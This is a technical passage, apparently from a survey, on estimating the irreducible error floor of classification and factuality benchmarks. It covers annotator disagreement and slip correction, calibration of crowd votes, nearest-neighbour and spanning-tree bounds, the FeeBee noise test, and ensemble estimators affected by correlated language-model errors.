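The upper limit above shows that the best possible model's accuracy is at least the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although researchers often treat that rate as the highest accuracy a model could reach. If annotators agree on 90% of items, the floor is at most 10%, so the best possible model matches a random annotator at least 90% of the time, and perhaps as much as 94.7%.

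For example, two annotators agree about the Nile with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that always answers "true" agrees with each of them 80% of the time because, unlike an annotator, it never gives the minority answer.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed this with simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one number per item. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, averaged 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the model's agreement with them averaged about 0.35. The model's agreement was still higher under many conditions when the two annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It was lower when the annotators relied heavily on information the model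 didn't have.

Real systems have also beaten annotator agreement. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 such systems, on tasks from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. A model can therefore exceed the agreement rate without having cheated or become superhuman, and a developer who stops improving a model when it reaches that rate may be stopping too early.

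A model's true accuracy is harder to estimate from such labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives lower bounds on it when only imperfect human labels exist. Any such bound has to assume that the model and the annotators don't share too many mistakes, such as popular misconceptions.

### Annotator mistakes make the floor look too high

Suppose every statement in a test is perfectly clear, but each annotator answers incorrectly 10% of the time through haste or inattention. The votes on every item will split about 90 to 10, so the plug-in estimate will be about 10%. Collecting more votes will only bring the estimate closer to 10%.

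That floor is correct when each test label comes from one randomly chosen annotator. If the labels come from a large panel or a careful expert, the true floor is zero.

Dawid and Skene published the classic method for separating annotators' mistakes from the true answers in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true answer and that each annotator has their own error rates. It first takes the majority vote as the true answer to each item. It then estimates how often each annotator departs from those answers, gives more reliable annotators more weight, updates the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Later versions also allow some items to be harder than others.

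Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, get by with less. They assume that all annotators are equally reliable and that their errors are independent, and recover the error rate from pairwise agreement alone. With two possible answers and the same error rate for both, the result is

annotator error rate = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

This formula also gave the lower limit for the floor in the previous calculation, but here it gives the annotators' error rate. If two annotators disagree on 18% of items, the formula gives an error rate of 10%, and the floor for a correct answer key is zero. If we assume instead that annotators never make mistakes, the same 18% puts the floor between 10% and 18%. We can't determine from the disagreement rate which assumption is right. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't help either, because it assumes one true answer per item and so treats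 all the disagreement over the tomato as annotator error.

Asking the same person twice does provide new information. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define an annotator's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Any other answer from that annotator is a slip. If people contradict themselves on a share r of repeated items, the slip rate s is

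s = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

With two possible answers, the vote share p for an answer then becomes

corrected share = (p − s) / (1 − 2s)

where any negative result counts as zero. Suppose the votes are 90 to 10. If annotators contradict themselves 18% of the time, s is 10% and the corrected split is 100 to 0, so the floor is zero. If they never contradict themselves, the 10% who dissent really do hold a different view, and the floor stays at 10%.

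Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of comments that annotators had rated as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated ratings. Where annotators split about 60–40, they contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies a slip rate of almost 18%. Correcting for these slips turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35. The floor for such a comment falls only from 40% to 35%, because most of the disagreement was real.

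The correction is only partial. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, which revealed those annotators' most frequent answers. The correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the value based on those answers. It also does nothing about stable mistakes. Someone who believes that goldfish forget everything within seconds will say so every time, and the method will count this as a sincere opinion even though it is false.

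### A classifier that beat the floor

Annotators can also be careful and consistent but have worse information than whoever wrote the answer key. This happened with CIFAR-10.

In 2009, researchers built CIFAR-10 by searching the internet for pictures of ten kinds of object, such as "cat" and "truck", shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels, and asking people to remove the mislabelled ones. In 2019, other researchers released CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. These annotators saw only the shrunken pictures, many of which are hard to make out.

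Ishida and colleagues estimated the floor from the CIFAR-10H votes and compared it with the error of a Vision Transformer, a strong image classifier. They split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, and each time the classifier's error was below the estimated floor, which in theory can't happen.

They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted to the test images, some of which also appear in the training data. They tried a version of the test set without those duplicates, and then a new set of similar images. The classifier did worse on both, much worse on the new images, but its error was still below the floor. Overfitting could therefore explain at most part of the result.

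The rest of the gap came from using different labels. The classifier's score used the original labels, which came from the search terms for the full-size pictures, while the floor used the votes of people who looked at thumbnails. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from those same votes, its error was about equal to the floor or slightly above it.

The estimated floor can be much higher than a classifier's measured error. From the same votes, Jeong and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.5% for telling animals from vehicles, about ten times the classifier's error on the original labels. With all ten classes, they estimated 4.6%, while the best classifier's error was 0.5%. For a similar set of clothing pictures, the estimate was 28%, while the best classifier's error was 3%.

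The mismatch also weakens the bias limit of 0.276 points described earlier. That limit was calculated using the classifier's error on the original labels as E, but it applies to the votes, which have a higher floor. If the floor for the votes could be as high as 1%, the same formula allows a bias of up to 1.4 points, which is still much lower than 55.7.

The same mistake is possible in factuality tests. If crowd workers judge claims from memory while the answer key comes from someone with access to the sources, the workers will disagree about many claims that the sources settle. Their votes reflect the error floor for judging claims from memory, which differs from the test's floor.

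### Correcting the votes against the answer key

Ushio and colleagues use the test's own labels to correct mismatched votes. For each item, their method requires a distorted soft label, such as a crowd's vote share, and one hard label from the process that the test uses. Most benchmarks with crowd votes already have both.

The method is isotonic calibration. Sort the items by their distorted soft labels, from lowest to highest. Then find new values that never decrease along this order and are as close as possible to the hard labels, in terms of squared difference. Wherever the hard labels run the wrong way, the method averages neighbouring items until the sequence no longer falls. Here it is on six invented statements:

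| Crowd's share for "true" | Label in the answer key | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | false | 0 |
| 0.3 | false | 0 |
| 0.4 | true | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | true | 1 |
| 0.8 | true | 1 |

The crowd's raw shares give a floor of 30%, and the calibrated values give 17%. Six statements are far too few in practice, because the hard labels in a small sample can agree by chance and make the floor look like zero. The bound on the estimate's error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of items, so ten times as many items cut it only by about half.

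The guarantee also requires the distorted soft labels to keep the statements in the right order, so a statement that is more likely than another to have the label "true" must also have a higher distorted soft label. The crowd can be much too unsure about everything, as with the thumbnails, as long as it ranks the items correctly. Ushio and colleagues extend the result to rankings with some random noise, such as that from having few votes, but the error is then larger.

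Popular misconceptions break this assumption. If 90% of the crowd believes the goldfish myth and only 60% accepts an obscure true statement, the false statement ranks above the true one. Calibration then averages the two kinds of statement, which makes unambiguous statements look ambiguous.

The same thing can happen even if the soft labels are perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the items with a soft label of 0.7, exactly 70% have the label "true". Suppose half of a test's statements are clearly true and half are clearly false, so the floor is zero. An annotator who gives every statement a soft label of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the statements are true, yet the estimated floor is 50%. Given enough data, averaging unlike items can raise the estimate but never lower it.

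Conference reviews may be an example of this. Ishida and colleagues estimated the floor for predicting whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, would accept a paper. They used the reviewers' average scores, calibrated against the final decisions, as soft labels. The estimates ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. But these floors apply only to predictions based on the average score alone. Someone who had also read the paper and the reviews might predict the decision better.

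On the CIFAR-10 and clothing pictures, calibration lowered the inflated estimates to far more plausible levels, but the results depend on the method. One alternative sorts the items into a fixed number of bins and averages each bin. With 25 bins, its estimate for the clothing pictures was still well above the error of an actual classifier. Ushio and colleagues also compared ten variants using FeeBee (explained in "Bounding the floor from one label per example"). Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best on most datasets.

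Errors in the answer key also become part of the calibrated floor. If 3% of the reference answers are random errors, the floor will include those 3 points. That is correct for estimating the chance of matching this key, but the 3 points don't measure how ambiguous the questions are.

### How far the estimates can differ

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, August 2026) shows how much the estimated floor can depend on the choice of method. Inoshita analysed GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each comment has only 3.41 annotators on average. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and tested a public classifier, which disagreed with a random annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita wanted to find out what share of that error no model could avoid.

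Inoshita first split each comment's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the floor and one for scoring the classifier. Without the split, the floor estimate would reflect quirks in the same votes used for scoring, and a classifier could look superhuman by accident.

| Method | Floor as a share of the classifier's error |
|---|---|
| Vote shares, after removing estimated slips | 0.38 |
| Raw vote shares | about 0.52 |
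| Methods that correct for having few votes | 0.90 to 1.03 |

The methods in the last row use the whole dataset to learn how ambiguous comments tend to be, which supplies information that three votes can't. They estimate that the classifier is already about as good as any model could be, while the estimate in the first row implies that a better model could remove more than 60% of its errors. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier's error rate was below the estimated floor, which Inoshita treats as a warning sign of a faulty estimate or leaked test labels.

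Inoshita therefore firmly claims only that at least about 33% of this classifier's error is irreducible. This figure is based on the lowest estimate, which fell to 0.34 under the least favourable settings. Raw vote shares make the floor look too low, and removing slips lowers it further, so the figure should be an underestimate. But the slip rates come from a statistical model of the votes, and nobody checked them by having people relabel the same comments. The model also assumes that slips are random. If many annotators misread sarcasm in the same way, the model treats this as real ambiguity, and the true share could be below 33%.

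The irreducible share of error also depends on the classifier. GPT-4o-mini, an older small language model, failed to match 52.6% of the labels. The same cautious method put the irreducible share of its error at 0.29, because the model made more mistakes of its own.

The cautious estimates were similar for other tasks, at 0.41 for an offensive-language classifier and 0.36 for an irony classifier. Statements of fact should be less ambiguous than emotions or irony, so these shares shouldn't be applied to a factuality test.

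### Fact-checking data with many labels

Few datasets seem to have many votes on each factual claim. The closest large one is ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes on each of 4,645 items, including the street vendor and traffic jam examples in the first section. Its annotators judge whether one text supports another, as a fact-checker does with evidence and a claim. But contested items were selected for the dataset, so its average floor is too high for ordinary items.

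Gordon and colleagues studied 50 articles that 26 freelance raters had marked as credible, not credible or unsure. The most popular answer for each article matched only 49.1% of the ratings, which puts the floor at 51%. Correcting for slips raises the match to 62.6% and lowers the floor to 37%. No rater saw the same article twice, so the study estimated the slip rate of 30% indirectly, by predicting each rater's answers from those of similar raters. On the toxicity data, this method gave a slip rate of 16%, compared with 12% when measured directly from repeated ratings. Judging the credibility of a whole article also involves more opinion than judging whether a single claim is true.

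CREDBANK asked people whether reported events had really happened. On about 23% of the events, no more than 70% of annotators agreed, so these events alone put the raw floor at 7% or higher. Some of these annotators may have lacked the facts, as with the thumbnails, so the floor for a well-researched answer key could be much lower.

### How many labels to buy

Anyone planning a new test has to choose between more items and more labels per item. Suppose the budget is 10,000 labels and the statements are a mix like the five in the first section, with a true floor of 17%. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far the plug-in estimate would be from the true floor. The typical error combines the bias with the random error.

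| Labels per statement | Statements | Bias | Random error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,333 | −6.1 | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 200 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

About 50 labels on each of 200 statements works best here. Three labels on each of 3,333 statements is the worst choice and the most misleading, because the estimate is badly biased but its small random error makes it look precise. This mix of statements is unusually hard because a fifth of them are equally likely to be labeled true or false. With fewer close calls, 10 or 20 labels per statement would be enough.

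After every statement has received five labels, the rest of the budget should go partly to statements whose labelers disagree and partly to a random sample of the unanimous ones. A statement like the one about the Nile gets five identical votes about a third of the time, and without more labels it would count as perfectly clear. The sampled statements should be weighted in the average so that they also represent the unanimous statements that were not sampled.

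A cheaper plan is to start with two independent labels on each of 1,000 statements. If the two labels differ on 2% of the statements, the floor is between about 1% and 2%, and for most purposes no more labels are needed. If they differ on 20%, the floor is between about 11% and 20%, and 50 labels on each of 200 randomly chosen statements would narrow that range.

It also helps to have annotators repeat about 500 of their judgements a few weeks later, when they have forgotten their first answers. If they slip about 10% of the time, this would measure their slip rate to within roughly two percentage points. The annotators should see the same sources as the people who write the answer key. Otherwise their votes will measure the wrong floor, however many votes are collected. Labels from language models are much cheaper, but the models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, a problem discussed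 in "Estimating the floor with several models".

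## Bounding the floor from one label per example

When collecting several labels per statement is too expensive, evaluators usually use the label of a similar statement in place of a second label. If two statements are so alike that annotators would treat them the same way, their labels are as informative about the floor as two labels on one statement.

This method works well when there are many items, a few numbers are enough to describe each one, and similar items tend to have the same label. Similar factual claims often have different labels, and the method can then estimate a floor of 50% when the true floor is zero.

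### Copying the nearest label

To compare items, a program represents each one as a point, a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. For text, these numbers usually come from an embedding model, a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other.

The nearest-neighbour rule predicts an item's label by copying the label of the closest other item. Suppose that item is so close that it has the same probability η of being labelled "true". The two labels then differ as often as two people's labels on the same item. With enough items, the rule's error rate therefore approaches d, the disagreement rate between two annotators, and the limits from the previous section apply:

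(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ floor ≤ d

Cover and Hart proved this in 1967. With unlimited data, copying the nearest label leads to at most twice as many errors as the best possible predictor would make. For C possible answers and an error rate of R, Renggli and colleagues give the lower limit as

R / (1 + √(1 − C × R / (C − 1)))

With two possible answers, this is the same as the limit above. If the rule is wrong on 10% of items, the floor is at least 5.3% with two answers and 5.1% with ten.

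A vote among several neighbours can narrow the range. With two possible answers and k neighbours (at least three), the floor lies between the vote's error rate divided by 1 + √(1/k) and the error rate itself. If a vote of nine neighbours is wrong 8% of the time, the floor is between 6% and 8%. Adding neighbours narrows the range more, but the added neighbours are further from the item, so their labels are less relevant to it.

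The upper limit holds for any amount of data, apart from sampling error, because the nearest-neighbour rule is a predictor and no predictor's average error can be below the floor. The lower limit is guaranteed only with unlimited data. In a small dataset, the nearest item may not be very similar, which adds errors and can push the calculated lower limit above the true floor.

### Counting edges in a spanning tree

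The Henze-Penrose bound, named after two statisticians, gives the same range by a different route. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, show how to calculate it from labelled data:

1. Turn every item into a point.
2. Join the points in a minimum spanning tree, which is the network that connects all of them with the shortest total length of line. One way to build it is to go through the possible links from shortest to longest and keep each one that doesn't close a loop. A tree over 2,000 items has 1,999 edges.
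3. Count the edges that join a "true" item to a "false" one.
4. Divide that count by the number of items. The result is an estimate of d.

With 200 such edges among 2,000 items, d is 10%. The lower limit is (1 − √0.8)/2, so the floor lies between 5.3% and 10%.

Two annotators who disagree on 10% of items give exactly the same range. As with nearest neighbours, this is because the two ends of an edge are close together, so with enough items they have nearly the same η. In the notation of Berisha and colleagues, the share of edges that join different classes approaches

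2pq × ∫ f₀(x) f₁(x) / (p f₀(x) + q f₁(x)) dx

where p and q are the shares of "false" and "true" items, and f₀ and f₁ describe how densely each class fills the space around a point x. At any point, η is q f₁(x) divided by the total density p f₀(x) + q f₁(x). Substituting this into the integral turns it into the average of 2η(1 − η), which is the rate at which two annotators disagree.

The method also gives the right answers in the extreme cases. If the true and false items form two separate clumps, only one edge joins the classes and the estimated floor is close to zero. If the labels are fair coin flips, about half the edges join the classes and both limits are close to 50%.

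Renggli and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbour rule makes almost the same count. The tree also includes some longer links that connect distant groups of items, so they expect the tree's estimate to be slightly higher.

*Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (Sekeh, Oselio and Hero, 2018) extends the method to tests with many classes by building a single tree over all the items. An earlier approach built a separate tree for every pair of classes, or 4,950 trees for 100 classes, and gave looser limits. The new lower limit is the formula above for C answers, where R is the share of edges that join items from different classes.

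### The Bhattacharyya bound and Fano's inequality

The Bhattacharyya bound is based on the average of √(η(1 − η)). If B is twice that average, then

(1 − √(1 − B²)) / 2 ≤ floor ≤ B / 2

B has a simple formula for many standard distributions, so anyone who can describe each class by a bell curve can compute it without comparing individual items. But the range it gives is wide. Its upper limit is never tighter than the Henze-Penrose one, because √(η(1 − η)) is never smaller than 2η(1 − η). Berisha and colleagues prove that its lower limit is no tighter either when the two classes are equally common.

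Fano's inequality starts from H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains after reading the item. Majumdar's reliability ceiling from "Deciding which errors count as irreducible" depends on the same quantity. For two possible answers, the inequality is

h(floor) ≥ H(Y|X), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If half a bit of uncertainty remains, the floor must be at least 11%, because h(0.11) is about 0.5. The floor can be at most half the remaining uncertainty, or 25% in this case, a limit that Sekeh and colleagues credit to Lin.

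Fano's inequality requires an estimate of H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. This estimate usually comes from a model's average prediction loss in bits, which is at least as large as H(Y|X). A weak model therefore makes the "lower limit" too high, as nearest neighbours do in small datasets.

The table compares the bounds on the five statements from the first section, whose true floor is 17%. It assumes unlimited data, so the differences come only from the formulas.

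| Bound | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya | 8.8% | 28.4% |
| Fano, with Lin's upper limit | 10.9% | 24.8% |
| Nearest neighbour or Henze-Penrose | 12.5% | 21.9% |

### Estimating the floor itself

Even the best of these ranges is more than nine points wide, so some researchers have tried to estimate the floor directly. In *Learning to Benchmark*, Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019) draw a ball around each item, count the items of each class inside it, and use the ratio of the counts to estimate η at that point. A large ball mixes unlike items and a small one contains too few, so they combine the estimates from balls of several sizes, with weights that make the main errors cancel.

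In theory, the typical error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N items, however many numbers describe each item. The proof assumes that the density of each class has at least as many derivatives as there are numbers per item. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, that means at least 784 derivatives, an assumption nobody could check from the data.

Noshad and colleagues estimate the floor for MNIST at 0.14%. Renggli and colleagues list a model with an error of 0.13%, which is one mistake fewer per 10,000 images. The difference is too small to refute the estimate, but if the estimate is right, models cannot improve any further on MNIST.

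Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, estimated the same floor at 0.011%, about 13 times lower. They used a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic pictures and can run in reverse to turn any picture back into noise. Because the network is reversible, it loses no information, so the generated pictures have the same floor as the noise. The noise follows one bell curve per class, which makes its floor easy to compute. For example, the floor is 15.9% for two equally common classes whose bell curves have centres two standard deviations apart.

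The result is exact for the pictures that the network generates, but these may differ from the real ones. On six of the 11 image datasets that Theisen and colleagues tried, the estimated floor was higher than the error of the best existing model, which suggests that the estimate was too high. For CIFAR-10, the estimated floor was 2.46%, while the best model had an error of 0.3%. They acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how far off such an estimate is. They also knew of no significant work that used flows to model the classes in text datasets accurately.

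Flows are more convincing as a source of test data with a known floor. Widening the bell curves raises the floor, so the researchers could make easy and hard versions of the same task. Image classifiers had error rates close to the floor on the easy versions but well above it on the hard ones.

### Testing an estimator with added noise

On real data, nobody knows the true floor, so it is hard to tell which estimator is best. FeeBee, a framework by Renggli and colleagues, tests estimators by adding a known amount of label noise and checking whether the estimate rises by the right amount.

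FeeBee replaces a share ρ of the labels with random ones, drawn evenly from the C possible answers. The floor then becomes

new floor = old floor + ρ × (1 − 1/C − old floor)

Redrawing 20% of the labels in a two-class test raises a floor of 5% to 14%, as in the formula. The best predictor still misses 5% of the untouched labels, which contributes 0.8 × 5% = 4% to the new floor, and half of the redrawn ones, which contributes 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

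The floor before noise is added is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best existing model, which gives a range for the floor at every noise level. If the best model has an error of 3.2%, for instance, then after redrawing 20% of two-class labels at random the floor must be between 10% and 12.6%. FeeBee penalises an estimator for how far its estimates fall outside this range as the noise goes from 0% to 100%. An estimator that always returned zero would give a valid lower limit on the original data, but its estimate would fall below the range once any noise was added.

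Renggli and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour methods, the spanning tree and several methods that estimate class densities on three image datasets and three sets of reviews. The best possible score is 0, and random guessing scores 1. The table shows the scores for each method's best settings.

| Dataset | Best lower limit | Spanning tree's lower limit | Best upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
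| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.00 | no result | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour voting gave the best lower limit on every dataset, but no method was consistently best for upper limits. The perfect score on Yelp is misleading because the best model's error there was 27.8%, which makes the allowed range so wide that almost any estimate falls inside it. Scores on the other two review datasets were much worse than on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

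These scores also overstate how well some of the methods work, because Renggli and colleagues chose the embedding and number of neighbours that gave the best FeeBee score. Someone with a new dataset could instead pick the embedding with the lowest estimate, since an embedding can lose information about an item but can't add any. This choice gave nearly the same scores for the single nearest neighbour and the spanning tree, but often noticeably worse ones for voting among several neighbours.

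FeeBee's noise is also purely random, while errors in real answer keys often follow a pattern, such as repeating popular misconceptions. An estimator can therefore do well on FeeBee and still treat a predictable error in a real answer key as a correct label.

### How many examples the bounds need

Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested the estimators on artificial data, where the true floor is known. They created four kinds of two-class problem, from two simple clusters to nested spheres, like a bull's-eye, with floors from 1% to 49%. For each combination of problem, sample size and number of features (the numbers that describe an item), they ran about 2,500 simulations. They wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide.

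Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. To meet the target on all four problems, they needed at least 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. On the easier problems, they could meet it with more features. On the nested spheres with 12 features, the range was still almost 15 points even with 2,500 examples per class. None of the estimators met all the study's requirements.

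The estimated limits also did not reliably bound the true floor. With two features, the best estimate was the nearest-neighbour error rate, which should be an upper limit. With more features, that rate became too high, and the midpoint of the two limits became more accurate, and then the lower limit did. The Henze-Penrose lower limit was often above the true floor. On a problem with several clusters per class, 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, it ranged from about seven points above the floor to four points below, and the upper limit was two to 18 points above.

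Theory also predicts that the spanning-tree estimate will do worse with many features. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper bound on the estimate's bias. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many items with two features and 65,536 times as many with eight, even for the smoothest densities the proof covers. The bound describes the worst case, so real data may need far fewer items.

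Text embeddings typically have hundreds of features or more, so it is surprising that nearest neighbours did so well on CIFAR-10. They probably did well because a good image embedding already puts most cats near other cats, so only a few directions in the space matter. Wheat and colleagues deliberately made every feature matter, and they note that this may not be true of real datasets.

### Why the bounds fail on factual claims

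The statements "F. Scott Fitzgerald was born in 1896" and "F. Scott Fitzgerald was born in 1897" differ by one digit, so an embedding model will place them very close together, even though the first is true and the second is false.

Embedding models are poor at telling numbers apart. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on retrieving texts whose relevance depended on a number. They averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests that the models mostly compare how numbers are written rather than how large they are. If so, 1896 and 1897, which share three digits, would get more similar embeddings than 1899 and 1900, although both pairs are one year apart.

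Suppose a test pairs each of 1,000 true statements about birth years with a false twin whose year is off by one. All the dates are on record and the answer key is correct, so the floor is zero. But each statement's nearest neighbour is probably its twin, and if so, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong every time. In the spanning tree, 1,000 edges join twins, and about half of the other 999 also join a true statement to a false one. That makes about 1,500 true-false edges for 2,000 items, or 75%.

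An estimated disagreement rate above one half is obviously wrong. Two independent labels on the same item can't differ more than half the time on average, and the formula for the lower limit would involve the square root of a negative number.

The problem is harder to notice if each person appears only once, with either the right year or a wrong one. The nearest neighbours are then statements about other people, with unrelated labels. About half the edges join different classes, so both limits come out at about 50%. That would be correct if the labels were assigned by coin flip, but here the true floor is still zero.

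A better embedding would not solve this. Even if it separated 1896 from 1897 perfectly, Ernest Hemingway's birth year would not help predict F. Scott Fitzgerald's. These methods learn only from the labels in the test, so they treat anything a predictor would need to know from elsewhere as ambiguity, which counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

One could also compute the estimate from the internal activations of a language model that already represents true and false statements differently. This would lower the estimate, but errors caused by gaps in that model's knowledge would still look irreducible, even though a better model could avoid them.

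### Where the bounds are still useful

A low estimate is informative even when the embedding is poor. If the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on 3% of a large test, the floor can't be much above 3%. A high estimate could come from ambiguous items or a bad embedding. On a factuality test, though, the error rate of the best language model is usually a better upper limit. In the FeeBee experiments, logistic regression, a very simple classifier, gave much better upper limits than the single nearest neighbour when both used the same embeddings.

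The lower limit is more useful when the question is what a few particular features can predict. Suppose a developer wants to detect a model's false answers from two signals: the probability the model assigns to its answer and how similar its answers are when it is asked again. If the developer collects 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies 20% of them, the lower limit is about 11%. With two features and this many examples, the estimate should be fairly reliable, so a developer who needs an error rate of 5% on such a mix should look for a third signal rather than a better classifier.

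FeeBee's check is worth repeating on the data at hand before relying on an estimate. If the estimate is 5% on a two-class test, redrawing 20% of the labels at random should raise it to about 14%. The check can't detect an estimate stuck at 50%, because the formula leaves 50% unchanged, but comparing the estimate with a real model's error rate would expose the problem.

Factuality tests sometimes contain true neighbours, especially when they combine several older datasets. The same claim may appear twice in different words, labelled by different annotators. Someone has to check that the names, dates and numbers match, because embedding similarity isn't a reliable test of this. If 15 of 300 such pairs have different labels, d is 5% and the floor for claims of this kind is between about 2.6% and 5%, before allowing for sampling error. The 15 mismatched pairs are a good place to start looking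 for errors in the answer key.

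## Estimating the floor with several models

Nearest-neighbour bounds fail on factual claims because they use no knowledge from outside the test. Language models have plenty of it, and asking ten models about a statement costs far less than asking ten people. An evaluator can average the models' answers and measure how much the error falls, or treat their disagreements as a sign of ambiguity. Both approaches work best when the models make mistakes independently, but language models often make the same mistakes.

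### The Tumer-Ghosh estimator

Averaging several classifiers removes some of their error above the floor but doesn't lower the floor itself. *Estimating the Bayes Error Rate Through Classifier Combining* (Tumer and Ghosh, 1996) uses this to estimate the floor, and their later chapter *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (1999) gives the derivation.

Take a classifier that looks at a single number x and answers "true" whenever x is above a cut-off. The best cut-off is the point where both answers are equally likely. A real classifier misses that point by some distance b, because its probability estimates are noisy, and it gives the less likely answer to every item in between. The cost of a wrong choice is zero at the best cut-off and grows steadily with distance from it, so the total cost is the area of a triangle with base b and height s × b:

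excess error = s × b² / 2

Here, s is the rate at which the probabilities of the two answers diverge. If the cut-off is right on average, the average of b² is the variance of b, so the excess error is proportional to this variance.

Now average the probability estimates of N equally noisy classifiers. If the noise in any two of them has a correlation of δ, the variance shrinks by the factor

k = (1 + δ(N − 1)) / N

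and the excess error shrinks with it. The floor stays the same, which leaves two equations:

single error = floor + excess

averaged error = floor + k × excess

Solving them gives

floor = (averaged error − k × single error) / (1 − k)

Suppose five classifiers have an error of 12% each, and 10% when averaged.

| δ | k | Excess of a single classifier | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.5 points | 9.5% |
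| 0.5 | 0.60 | 5 points | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 12.5 points | −0.5% |

The floor can't be negative, so δ can't be above about 0.79 here. Below that, the same two error rates fit any floor from zero to 9.5%. If the evaluator wrongly assumes that the classifiers err independently, the estimated floor will include errors that a better model could avoid.

Measuring δ is hard because it is the correlation between errors in the probabilities, and calculating those errors requires the true soft labels. Anyone who had those labels could calculate the floor directly by averaging min(η, 1 − η). Counting how often the classifiers are wrong on the same items isn't a safe substitute, because two perfect classifiers will both be wrong whenever an annotator gives the minority label, even though neither has any excess error.

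Tumer and Ghosh estimated the correlations for neural networks that identify underwater objects from sonar. Two training runs of the same network had correlations of 0.77 to 0.89, while two different kinds of network trained on the same measurements had correlations of 0.21 to 0.38. With their results for one set of measurements, the formula gives a floor of 3.7% from seven runs of one kind of network and 2.2% from seven runs of the other, although the two floors should be equal. The 3.7% estimate used a δ of 0.89 and would have been 1.5% with a δ of 0.93.

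Later versions tried to avoid the problem. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation using Classifier Ensembles*, Tumer and Ghosh (2003) describe one version that measures the dependence between classifiers with mutual information and another that uses only the classifiers' disagreements about the label. They report that these methods beat older ones on data with a known floor.

None of this corrects for errors that all the classifiers share. The derivation assumes that each cut-off is right on average. If all the classifiers err in the same direction, averaging does not reduce that part of the error, and the formula adds all of it to the estimated floor. In the example with δ = 0.5, the 7% could consist of four percentage points of real ambiguity and three of shared error.

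### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

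Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since two models that both answer correctly will both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Evaluators therefore also use agreement among models to flag suspect labels, as described in "Auditing the reference answers".

A panel of models reduces the variance by as much as 1/k independent voters would, so k is a convenient summary of the panel's value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this number of voters for nine models from seven developers, using 1,000 ChaosNLI items with 100 human votes each. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did the same for models that choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) did so for models that check product labels. All three used the correlation between models in whether their answers were right or wrong, which is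 easier to measure than δ.

| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
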